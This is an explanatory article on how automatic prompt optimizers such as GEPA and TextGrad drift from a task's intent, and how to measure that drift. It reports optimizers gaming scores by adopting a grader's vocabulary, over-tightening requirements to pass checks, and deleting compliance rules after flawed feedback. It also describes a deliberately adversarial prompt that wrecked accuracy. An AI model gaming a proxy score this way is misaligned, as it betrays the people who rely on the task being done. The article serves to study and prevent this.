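# Keeping Automatically Optimized Prompts Faithful to Their Original Task

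## What does it mean for an optimized prompt to drift from its task?

A prompt is the text a person gives a language model to set it a task. Someone chatting with a model writes a prompt for one occasion and can see at once whether the reply is good enough. A company that builds a product on a model writes the prompt once, and its software sends that text ahead of every customer's message. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Prompts Don't Say* that such prompts can run to thousands of words and have to work across many situations.

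Suppose an online shop uses a model to handle refund questions. (The shop and its figures are invented for illustration.) The model's prompt reads: "Answer questions about refunds from the policy. Do not promise a refund before a person approves it. If the policy does not cover a case, say so."

A prompt optimizer is a program that rewrites a prompt like this one and keeps the versions that do well on example tasks. It usually relies on a language model itself. The seed prompt is the text the shop wrote, a candidate prompt is any rewritten version, and the score is the number the optimizer is designed to raise. For the refund desk, the score is the share of chats that customers mark as solved. The optimizer changes only the prompt's text, not the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

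*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real support assistant much like the refund desk. Its prompts are revised automatically and selected by score, because writing them by hand could take weeks for a single line of business. In a two-week trial on live traffic, the share of questions that users settled through self-service rose by 9.0 percentage points. The trial also changed how the assistant looks up articles, so the gain can't be attributed to the prompts alone. To guard against the kind of loss in the refund example, the engineers treat LinkedIn's business rules as fixed constraints and reject any candidate prompt that violates them.

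### One optimization loop, step by step

*Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) summarizes three earlier methods for rewriting prompts automatically. APE had a model generate candidate instructions from demonstrations of a task. OPRO based new proposals on past instructions and their scores. ProTeGi combined written feedback on a prompt with a search that keeps several candidates at each step.

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, builds on all of this, and *ESPO* (2026) credits it with state-of-the-art results. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, set out the procedure in full. A developer supplies a seed prompt, a collection of example tasks, and a function that returns a score for each output and, where possible, a written comment on what went wrong. GEPA divides the examples into one set for learning and another for choosing between candidates, and scores the seed on the choosing set.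 Then the loop begins:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, which at the start holds only the seed.
2. It runs that prompt on a small batch of learning examples (three at a time in the experiments) and records the inputs, the model's reasoning, the outputs and the comments.
3. A language model reads the current prompt together with these records, works out what in the prompt led to the failures, and writes a replacement.
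4. GEPA runs the replacement on the same small batch. If the average score does not rise, the replacement goes no further.
5. If it does rise, the replacement joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole choosing set.

When the budget of test runs is spent, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the choosing set.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to step 1. An optimizer that always works on its current best prompt tends to keep refining one idea until the budget runs out. GEPA instead finds the prompts that do best on each example in the choosing set. It drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every example, then picks at random from the rest, with odds proportional to the number of examples on which each prompt does best. A prompt with a middling average can therefore stay in the pool because it handles a few hard cases well.

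The wording changes in step 3, so the instructions for that step matter. DSPy, a programming framework that includes GEPA, prints the default template in *GEPA Advanced*. The template contains the current prompt, the examples and the feedback, followed by instructions to infer a detailed description of the task, collect specialized facts about it, and write a new instruction. It has no instruction to keep the current prompt's requirements. Developers can replace the template, though the documentation recommends that most of them start with the default. On the refund desk, a batch of three chats might include two where the customer complained, "You never told me if I'm getting my money back." A model given those complaints will reasonably infer that the assistant should be more definite.

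GEPA is good at raising the scores it optimizes. Agrawal and colleagues tested it on six benchmarks covering mathematics, multi-step question answering, fact checking, instruction following and privacy. With the small open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9, using about 3,900 test runs per benchmark on average. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 after 24,000 runs per benchmark, though it scored higher than GEPA on one set of competition mathematics problems, 38 to 32. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2, an earlier optimizer that tunes instructions and worked examples together. In a low-data experiment in *MAGE* (2026), however, GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% at test time, while the unmodified seed prompt scored 62.4%.

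These scores don't establish whether the rewritten prompts still did what their authors wanted. Discussing that question requires defining a few terms.

### Wording, intent, score and behavior

The wording of a prompt is its text, and the behavior is what the model does with that text across the inputs it receives. The score is a number computed from the behavior. The task intent is what the people responsible for the task want done, including requirements they did not write down. A requirement is one testable part of that intent, such as "do not promise a refund before approval."

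Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a formal setup that keeps these apart. Let $p$ be the prompt, $x$ an input such as a customer's message, and $y$ the model's reply, which the model draws from a distribution $q(y \mid p, x)$. Let $R(x,y)$ measure how well the reply serves the intent and $\hat{R}(x,y)$ the score it earns. Averaging over inputs and replies gives two quantities for each prompt:

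$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)], \qquad \hat{J}(p) = \mathbb{E}[\hat{R}(x,y)].$$

The prompt's wording is $p$, the model's behavior is $q$, and the optimizer tries to increase the score $\hat{J}$. Drift is a change in the prompt that makes the model's behavior serve the task intent less well, whatever happens to the score. A change from $p$ to $p'$ is drift when $J(p') < J(p)$, where $J$ is the true reward. $J$ can't be measured directly, and Wahi calls it an idealization that people approximate through expert review or independent tests.

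Under this definition, a prompt has not drifted if its score rises while $J$ stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a production system in which one language model found defects and explained them, and another graded the explanations. An optimizer raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the vocabulary that the grader rewarded, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Judged by precision alone, the prompt had not drifted.

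Other papers use the word differently. *POaaS* (2026) guards against "intent drift" by rejecting edits that move the text too far from the original, which in effect treats wording as a proxy for intent. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) defines drift as the share of previously solved examples that the new prompt gets wrong. This is a useful measure of behavior, but "solved" means solved according to the score, so a prompt could break a requirement that no example tests and still have zero drift. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) uses "prompt drift" for the cumulative effect of many small fixes, each harmless on its own, that together degrade something they weren't meant to change. This comes closest to the sense used here, except that here a single rewrite can also cause drift.

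### Two rewrites of the refund prompt

Suppose the optimizer proposes this candidate for the refund desk: "Answer questions about refunds from the policy, and name the rule you relied on. Do not promise a refund before a person approves it; explain that a colleague will review the request and reply by email. If the policy does not cover a case, say so and offer to pass the question on." This candidate, which we will call the clarifying rewrite, is longer than the seed and adds three things the shop never asked for, but each of them helps the assistant do the task the seed was written for.

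Another candidate, which we'll call the promising rewrite, reads: "Answer questions about refunds from the policy. When a request meets the policy's conditions, confirm that the refund is on its way, so that the customer leaves with a definite answer. If the policy does not cover a case, say so." It keeps two of the seed's three sentences word for word and sounds like good customer service, but it replaces the seed's ban on early promises with an instruction to make them.

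The shop tries all three prompts on 100 chats each, with these invented results:

| Prompt | Chats that customers mark as solved | Chats with a promise before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 61 | 3 |
| Clarifying rewrite | 67 | 2 |
| Promising rewrite | 74 | 38 |

Customers rate a chat when it ends, days before a reviewer decides whether to refuse the refund. Promising a refund can therefore earn a good rating even if the reviewer later refuses it. An optimizer that uses only the middle column keeps the rewrite that promises refunds.

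The right-hand column is a violation rate, the share of cases in which the output breaks a given requirement. Combining both columns into a single $R$ would require deciding how much a premature promise counts against a solved chat. Compared with the seed, the promising rewrite gains 13 solved chats and adds 35 premature promises, so it is an improvement only if the shop would accept about 2.7 such promises for each extra solved chat. Some shops might, but this one prohibited them outright, which suggests that it had no such trade-off in mind. That is a good reason to track each requirement separately.

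### The same words, followed differently

A careful reader can often catch drift by comparing the rewritten prompt with the original, as the refund rewrites suggest. This comparison fails when a requirement stays in the prompt but the model stops following it.

*Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) measures this drift in prompts optimized by GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad (which edits prompts in response to written criticism) for a multi-step question-answering task. The initial prompt required the model to output only a JSON object, a format that other software can parse. The optimized prompts kept that requirement, but 38.9% of outputs under GEPA's prompts opened with reasoning, as did 62.2% under MIPROv2's and 25.7% under TextGrad's, compared with 2.7% under the initial prompt. The reasoning helped, and the share of exactly correct answers rose from 19% to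 between 55% and 64%.

How much this matters depends on the software that receives the output. When outputs were limited to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), a parser recovered an answer every time. When they were limited to 200, it failed on 14% to 47% of outputs, depending on the optimizer, compared with under 1% before optimization, even though the instruction had not changed. Most outputs from the initial prompt also broke the instruction, by wrapping the object in formatting marks, but a parser can strip those.

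Agrawal and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme case. They reversed GEPA's goal so that it searched for additions that would lower GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt kept the task description and the required answer format, with remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins scattered between them. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the format's placeholder instead of an answer. An ordinary run is unlikely to search for such a prompt, but the result shows that an instruction can remain in a prompt and still lose its effect. Even an unchanged prompt can produce different behavior after the provider updates the model.

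A prompt's wording can also change almost completely while its intent survives. In PUPA, one of GEPA's benchmarks, a trusted model rewrites a user's private question before passing it to an outside model. The seed prompt was two sentences long, while the evolved one contains pages of rules on replacing names, places and dates with general descriptions. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the score, which combines answer quality with the amount of private information leaked, rose from 78.6 to 94.5. Because the score measures both goals of the task, the rise is fair evidence of fidelity, though an average of the two could still rise if one got worse.

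### Why the intent is hard to pin down

The definition of drift depends on an intent that nobody has fully written down, and the seed prompt is a poor substitute for it. In GEPA's question-answering benchmark, one seed was just "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It names the inputs and the output but not what would make a query good. Yang and colleagues call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several inconsistent behaviors all count as valid readings of it. The refund prompt has similar gaps, since it doesn't specify whether the assistant may offer store credit or what it should do when a customer threatens to dispute the charge with the bank. The shop presumably has views on both, and an optimizer could violate them while leaving every word of the seed in place.

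The people responsible for a task may also disagree about what it requires. At the refund desk, the support manager might be happy with the reply "This looks eligible, and a colleague will confirm it today," while the shop's lawyer might consider it a promise. Yang and colleagues state that a task has no fixed set of requirements, because priorities differ between developers and settings. To build their own list, they had three people mark the requirements each found important, and kept every requirement that at least one of them chose. A stricter rule could have produced a shorter list, and so a narrower definition of drift.

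The same rewrite can be an improvement for one purpose and drift for another. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA optimized a prompt for a DeepSeek model on a set of math problems. The new prompt instructed the model to give only the final boxed answer, without the explanation that used to follow its reasoning. Exact matches rose from 85.2% to 90.8%, and responses came 30% faster. This is an improvement for a program that collects answers, but a student who wants to learn the method loses the explanation they need. The exact-match score does not reflect this difference.

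Some rewrites fall between making a requirement clearer and making it needlessly strict. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, found that TextGrad had turned a request for "at least 50" sentences into one for "exactly 65." Any text of 65 sentences satisfies the original request, but the new prompt rules out most of what the author would have accepted. They asked a language model to flag prompts that gamed the evaluation in this way, and it flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts, 37% of those from their own optimizer, and 12.8% of the original prompts, which no optimizer had touched. The comparison between optimizers probably holds, but the absolute rates depend on what the model counts as gaming, and people would disagree about that.

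The intent can also change, since people revise their criteria as they see outputs. The refund team may read the clarifying rewrite, realize they had wanted the relevant rule named all along, and adopt the rewrite. The approved version then replaces the seed as the reference prompt against which they should measure the next change. If a later candidate stops naming the rule, it has drifted, even though the seed never mentioned one.

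## Why do prompts drift when a machine rewrites them?

The refund prompt could have lost its ban on early promises in two ways. The model that rewrote the prompt might have dropped the ban by accident, which we will call erosion. Or the optimizer might have compared rewrites with and without the ban and kept one without it because customers rated those chats higher, which we will call selection. Erosion requires only repeated rewriting, while selection causes harm only when breaking a requirement raises the score.

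### What repeated rewriting loses

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied erosion in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They gave a language model a human-written text and an instruction, passed the output to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and continued for 50 steps. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. At each step they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

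They fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value, $y_{50} = a + b\,y_0$, to find out where the texts were heading. When $b$ lies between −1 and 1, repeating the 50 steps brings every text toward the same resting value, $a/(1-b)$, and $1-b$ measures the strength of the pull. If $b$ is 0.2, for example, 50 steps remove 80% of a text's initial distance from the resting value. Every combination of model, instruction and property had a resting value. The pull was weakest for rephrasing and strongest for continuing. Toxicity soon fell to near zero, while length rose with some models and fell with others. In many chains, the texts kept changing well after the first step, so the first rewrite would have been a poor predictor of the fiftieth.

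GEPA's default template has no instruction to keep the old requirements, so it constrains the rewrite less than the rephrasing task does, and prompts may drift more than the rephrasing results suggest. But a prompt's tone and length are only loosely related to whether a particular instruction survives.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether facts survive repeated translation. They took 150 passages each from book summaries, film scripts and news articles, and had a model translate each passage from English into another language and back 100 times. A second model split the output into single statements and checked each one against the original. In one original news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs wrecked a £50,000 car. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined, and in the version after 100, a small car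 received $50,000 in compensation.

The loss depended heavily on the languages used. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, news articles lost accuracy roughly four times as fast when translated through Thai as through French. When each round passed through four languages and two models took turns, only about 5% of the statements still agreed with the original after ten rounds.

Translation is a harsher test than prompt rewriting, which usually stays in one language. In a closer comparison, models rephrased 30 news articles over 100 rounds, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. Accuracy still declined and had not clearly leveled off by the last round. The accuracy check covers only statements in the later text, so it detects changed statements but not missing ones, which are the main concern in a prompt.

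Lowering the temperature and using a stricter prompt both slowed the loss. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Near zero, texts translated through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1.0 they kept getting worse. The stricter prompt forbade the model to add, omit or modify any detail. An optimizer can't fully adopt either remedy because it needs candidate prompts that differ from one another.

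Erosion doesn't always continue at the same pace. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of repeated paraphrasing, most models' texts became less similar to the original at the first step, and then the similarity stayed roughly steady. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model than the ones Mohamed and colleagues used, preserved meaning best. All the models in these experiments are small or dated by the standards of late 2026, so current optimizers may well lose less meaning.

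*RiOT* (2025) uses the term "semantic drift" for edits that overwrite crucial parts of a prompt. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) suggests that this can happen when the rewriting model works only from failures, because its fixes may delete the instructions behind the successes, which the optimizer later has to rediscover. But if no example tests an instruction, losing it causes no visible failure, so the model gets no signal to restore it.

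### How long an untested clause survives

Suppose each rewrite keeps a particular clause with probability 0.98, a figure invented for illustration. If the score never tests the clause and a lost clause never returns, the probability that it survives 50 rewrites is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

The clause has a 50% chance of being lost within about 34 rewrites. After 50 rewrites, a prompt with ten such clauses would keep three or four of them on average, and the chance of keeping all ten would be about 4 in 100,000. Each rewrite would need a 99.9% chance of preserving a clause for that clause to have a 95% chance of lasting through all 50.

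The exponent counts only the rewrites between the seed and the final prompt, not the candidates the optimizer discarded. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) ran GEPA for 2,250 test runs and ended with 9 prompts in the pool when they used 256 examples to choose between candidates, and 91 when they used 16. The final prompt's line of descent can't be longer than the pool, and it is usually much shorter because several prompts can share a parent. After five rewrites, the clause in our example still has a 90% chance of being there. Erosion is therefore a modest risk in a single short run, but it becomes serious when a team optimizes the same prompt every month, starting each time from the latest version.

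A constant survival rate is also a simplification. In a 50-step chain in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), a story changed in bursts, with little change between them. The word "magic" lasted almost to the end, while "learn" disappeared within the first few steps. If prompts behave similarly, the calculation underestimates how many clauses survive. Suppose half the clauses always survive and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.96. The average for one rewrite is still 0.98, but after 50 rewrites about 56% of the clauses remain instead of 36%, because the remaining clauses are increasingly the ones that always survive. The calculation overestimates survival when a model rewrites a long prompt whole and loses most of it in one step. It does not apply to requirements that nobody wrote down, since those have no clause to copy.

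### Why picking the best score also picks for error

Selection works on the difference between what a prompt is worth and what it scores. Recall that $J(p)$ measures how well the behavior under prompt $p$ serves the task intent, and $\hat{J}(p)$ is the score. If both use the same scale, we can write

$$\hat{J}(p) = J(p) + \varepsilon(p),$$

where $\varepsilon(p)$ is the error. Part of the error is luck, because the optimizer tests each candidate on a limited number of examples. The rest is a lasting mismatch, such as a customer rating that arrives before anyone has decided on the refund. An error that is the same for every candidate does no harm, as Wahi points out, since it leaves their ranking unchanged.

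When errors differ between candidates, a candidate can win because it is good or because the score overrates it. The winner of a large field has usually benefited from both. Suppose that true quality varies between candidates with standard deviation $s$ and error with standard deviation $e$, and that the two are independent and roughly normal. In the selection model that Hu and Tang use, the best of $K$ candidates then beats the average score by

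$$\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. On average, a fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of that lead is real. With $s=3$ and $e=4$, the best of four leads by 5.2 points, of which 1.9 are quality and 3.3 are error. The best of sixteen leads by 8.9 points, made up of 3.2 and 5.7. Searching more widely thus increases the error in the winner's score, but it also finds a better prompt. Independent error exaggerates progress without reversing it.

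Drift requires a different kind of error, one that grows as quality falls. Without the assumption of independence, the expected difference in quality between the winner and the average candidate is

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(J)+\mathrm{Cov}(J,\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{J})}}.$$

This is negative when $\mathrm{Cov}(J,\varepsilon)$ is below $-\mathrm{Var}(J)$. Selection therefore makes the prompt worse when the candidates that serve the task badly tend to gain more in error than they lose in quality. The promising rewrite from the refund desk raised the score by 13 points. If the shop considers the service 20 points worse, the error has grown by 33 points, which is more than the loss in quality.

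Even then, a narrow search may avoid the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example about a model's outputs that we can apply to candidate prompts. Of the candidates, 49% are good (quality 0.9, score 0.62), 49% are mediocre (quality 0.6, score 0.48), and 2% exploit the score (quality 0.4, score 0.64). An optimizer that draws one candidate at random gets an average quality of 0.74. If it draws four and keeps the highest scorer, the average rises to 0.84, because exploits rarely appear and selection mostly removes mediocre candidates. With fifty draws, the average falls to 0.58, because an exploit appears 64% of the time and has the highest score whenever it does. The early improvement isn't guaranteed. In a similar calculation by Wahi, the score overrates a bad output that is already common, and quality falls from the start.

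Hu and Tang measured how much of the error comes from luck. They ran GEPA with only 16 examples for choosing between candidates, then tested the chosen prompts on 600 new examples. On TREC, where the model sorts questions by type, the selection score rose by 38.8 points, but accuracy on the new examples rose by only 19.2. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' requests, the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. With 256 examples for selection, the two figures differed by at most 3 points on every task. More examples reduce the error from luck, but they don't correct a lasting mismatch between the score and the task, so the refund desk could collect many more customer ratings and still choose the rewrite that promises refunds.

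### Rewarded, ignored and penalized requirements

Whether a requirement stays in the prompt therefore depends on how the score changes when the assistant breaks it. We can extend the earlier calculation to show how large this effect is. Suppose the optimizer generates four candidates in each round and always adopts one. Each candidate independently has a 2% chance of dropping a given clause. Assume that if dropping the clause changes the score at all, the change is large enough to decide which candidate wins.

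| Effect on the score of dropping the clause | Example at the refund desk | Chance that the clause survives 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls | Answer from the policy | Over 99.99% |
| No effect | Say so if the policy does not cover a case, when no test chat involves such a case | 36% |
| Score rises | Do not promise a refund before a person approves it | 2% |

A clause that raises the score disappears only if all four candidates drop it in the same round, while a clause that lowers the score disappears as soon as any candidate drops it. If a clause has no effect on the score, selection is random with respect to it, so its chance of surviving depends on the number of rounds but not on the number of candidates.

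Optimization should therefore preserve the requirements that the score rewards, although it may make them stricter than their author intended. This is consistent with a change that Singhal and colleagues found in TextGrad's output, from "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65." A model that aims for 50 sentences will sometimes write 48 and fail the check, while one that aims for 65 has a margin. The check doesn't reward a prompt for also allowing other passing lengths, such as 52, so optimization can remove that freedom.

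The 2% figure for penalized requirements is probably too optimistic, because optimizers such as GEPA use feedback to guide their rewrites. If the feedback includes complaints about the lack of a definite answer, far more than one candidate in fifty will drop the ban. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a production case in which this happened. A fault in the data pipeline had labeled an agreement as compliant even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission but was marked wrong, and the optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. This is a single incident without a comparison run, but the engineers could trace each step.

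The table shows only whether a clause stays in the prompt. A penalized requirement can also fail while its wording stays in the prompt, as the JSON rule did in the question-answering prompts described earlier.

### The same rewriter with and without selection

Separating erosion from selection requires running the same rewriting model with and without selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing this. In its experiments, populations of 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers over 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their prompts, which all descended from a two-sentence seed that described an arithmetic service and told the agent to submit its answer with a tool. When an agent left the population, the same model created its replacement by writing a variation of another agent's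 prompt. The rewriting model received no feedback and no information about the payments.

In one market, agents paid a fine for wrong answers. In another, they paid for every token they produced but not for wrong answers. Bankrupt agents left, and each replacement inherited from one of the five most profitable survivors. In the runs without selection, two random agents left each round, and their replacements inherited from random parents. Each condition had ten runs.

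| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The collapse to 10% matters most for drift. Nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers, but agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right, with a correlation of 0.82 between token use and accuracy across all agents. Charging for tokens therefore selected against accuracy as well, and the surviving prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory." A requirement missing from the scoring formula may thus be penalized in practice. For example, a refund desk that scored its assistant on short replies could lose the warning that a person must approve the refund, even if nobody objected to the warning.

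Accuracy rose without selection, but with only ten runs the change was not statistically significant. If the change is real, the rewriting model tends to produce longer and more careful prompts, which happened to help here. Comparing results only with the seed prompt would then overstate how much selection contributed to the gain in the first market and understate how much it contributed to the loss in the second.

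The experiment also suggests how much faster selection can remove a clause than rewriting alone. With two prompts replaced each round, a prompt in the runs without selection was on average only three or four rewrites away from the seed, and turnover was almost the same in the market that charged for tokens. After that many rewrites, a clause with a 98% chance of surviving each one would still be there more than 90% of the time.

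Selection can also spread accidental losses. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder, which never happened without selection. If that founder's prompt had lost a clause by chance, all its descendants would have started without that clause.

Pilgrim and colleagues tracked accuracy and token use, but not whether particular instructions survived. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) also removes selection to isolate how a model rewrites on its own, but it studies computer programs. No published experiment appears to have taken a realistic prompt with many requirements, rewritten it with and without selection, and counted which requirements survived. For an optimizer like GEPA, such a test would also have to withhold the comments that accompany the score, because they influence the rewriting model even without selection.

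### When optimization makes the intent clearer

The same pressures can also produce changes that a prompt's author would want. When wrong answers incurred fines, the arithmetic prompts gained instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. The seed prompt included neither instruction, but anyone running an arithmetic service would want both. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, part of GEPA's gain on math problems came from writing the answer key's existing conventions into the prompt, such as exact values instead of decimals and a letter in parentheses for multiple-choice answers.

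Gains of this kind can carry over to new cases. On the largest suite in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a set of 100 contract-editing cases, optimization raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases it used and by 10.5 points on the 19 held out. This is good evidence against memorization, but the same language-model judge scored both groups, so its blind spots would affect both figures.

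Most of the benefit seems to come early. When Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite one-sentence instructions for TREC, between 75% and 100% of the first rewrites improved accuracy on new examples. Across all their tasks, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the prompt they were meant to replace. A newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, made about nine-tenths or more of its total gain in the first round. When it started from an already good instruction, only 5% of its rewrites for TREC were improvements, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 14 points. These figures measure only accuracy. Every further rewrite also adds harm through erosion, so a long run on a well-written prompt risks losing more than it could gain.

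## How can drift from the original intent be measured?

A team can check whether a rewrite has lost something by comparing it with a reference prompt, either the seed or a later version the team has approved. Comparing the two texts gives a textual distance and takes almost no compute. Running both prompts on the same inputs and comparing the outputs gives a behavioral distance, which takes more compute but is closer to what the team cares about.

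### Counting changed words

Word-level edit distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Deleting "Do not" from "Do not promise a refund before a person approves it" takes two edits and leaves an instruction to promise refunds before anyone approves them. The faithful paraphrase "Wait for human approval before offering money back" takes nine, because every word of the original except "before" must be replaced or deleted.

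The reversal takes two word edits and the paraphrase takes nine, so their edit distances are 0.2 and 0.9 as a share of the original's ten words. Any limit on edit distance high enough to accept the paraphrase also accepts the reversal.

The full rewrites from the refund desk give the same result. The clarifying rewrite adds 26 words and changes nothing else, so its distance from the seed is 26. The promising rewrite replaces one sentence, which takes 23 edits. A team that preferred the smaller distance would choose the prompt that promises refunds.

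Edit distance mismeasures drift because it gives every word the same weight. The measure in *POaaS*, $D(x,x') = 1 - \mathrm{sim}(x,x')$, combines several scores for shared wording and probably has the same weakness. Such measures are still good at locating changes, so a list of edits can show a reviewer where to look even when the total is a poor measure of drift.

### Embeddings and negation

An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors $u$ and $v$:

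$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

*Sem-DPO* (2025), a method for rewriting image-generation prompts, measures "semantic drift" as the cosine distance between the rewritten prompt and the user's prompt. Cosine distance is usually 1 minus cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. *SAHOO* (2026) halves this distance so that it lies between 0 and 1, and applies it to a system's successive responses. Both measures can detect an important change in meaning only if it noticeably changes the direction of the text's vector.

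Negation is a hard test of that assumption. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took pairs of sentences that people had rated as nearly equivalent and used software to write a simple negation of the first sentence in each pair. On average, eight general-purpose embedding models placed the paraphrase closer to the original than the negation in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. One original was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity," paraphrased as "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity." Of the nine models Cao ran on this example, eight scored the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. With looser paraphrases, rated between roughly and mostly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time.

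Newer models have the same difficulty. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (2026) tested more than 25 of them on telling consistent statements from contradictory ones. When the contradictory statement was worded almost identically to the original, the best model, from the Qwen3 family, was correct 57% of the time. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large was correct 15.5% of the time, so it usually placed the contradiction closer to the original.

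*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) offers a better explanation for these results than that embeddings ignore negation: a change of vocabulary can move an embedding more than a reversal does. Its first comparison used natural examples, in which reversing a decision changes a word or two and restating it changes most of the words. The reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 cases. The reversals shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original (distinct words in common divided by distinct words in either text), while the restatements shared about 6%. A second experiment controlled for this overlap, and the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons, so embedding models do register reversals.

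This is little reassurance to a team checking prompts, because the natural examples are the ones it will meet. Vocabulary overlap with the original refund rule is 78% when "Do not" is deleted and 6% for the paraphrase. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026), which concerns software that reuses stored answers, states that if an invalid text scores at least as high as a valid one, every threshold that admits the valid text also admits the invalid one.

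A change can also have little effect on the similarity score of a longer passage. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence says that grant funding "may be available." Changing this to "may very well be available" gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gives 0.98. A single clause in a prompt of several thousand words would presumably affect the score even less.

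Cosine similarity does better with ordinary rewording. In tests of *perturber* (2026), a service that rewrites text while trying to preserve its meaning, cosine similarity correlated with a language model's judgments of whether the meaning had survived, while edit distance barely did. Developers can also adjust embeddings to better separate paraphrases from negations. When Cao gave more weight to the dimensions that did this best, the success rate rose from 77% to 82%. On a harder test that mixed negations with antonyms, weights learned from 200 examples raised it from 59% to 74%. Embeddings can therefore help flag a prompt that has moved to a different subject, but they are weak evidence that a single clause has kept its meaning.

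### Entailment tests and model judges

An entailment test asks whether one text implies another. A classifier answers that it does, that the two contradict each other, or that neither holds. To check a prompt, a team can restate each requirement as a claim, such as "The assistant must not promise a refund before a person approves it," and test whether the candidate prompt implies it. For requirements $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the share that the prompt $p$ still implies is

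$$C(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,p \Rightarrow r_i\,],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the implication holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Because the test runs in one direction, it does not penalize useful additions. The clarifying rewrite implies everything in the seed, so it scores 1 despite its 26 extra words. The test can also distinguish a missing requirement from a reversed one. It may still misjudge the promising rewrite, which never mentions approval. A classifier would find a contradiction only if it inferred that telling a customer during the chat that the refund is "on its way" means promising it before anyone has reviewed it. $C(p)$ covers only the requirements someone has listed.

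A team can show a general language model the original and candidate prompts and ask whether they call for the same behavior. It can also show the model only the candidate, ask it to list everything an assistant would have to do to comply, and compare that list with the original requirements. The second method keeps the original wording from influencing the answer, but the list may omit a requirement simply because the model summarized too briefly.

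Such judges often agree closely with people, but this agreement can mean less than it seems to. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), people reviewed 1,072 pairs of questions that had passed an automatic check for equivalence, and agreed with the check on 97% to 98% of them. This shows that accepted pairs are usually equivalent, but not how many altered questions the check would miss. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports 94% agreement between people and a judge, but the judge found only 5 altered meanings among 2,400 rewordings, so a judge that approved everything would have given almost the same answers.

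*Edit Recommendation* (2026) includes a more balanced test of a judge that decides whether two requests to edit a text would lead to the same edit. The judge had called half of the 100 pairs a match and rejected the other half. A person who couldn't see the judge's answers agreed with 93 of them.

Negation is also worth checking separately. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Comparing two prompts is a different task, but a judge with this weakness might overlook a missing "not."

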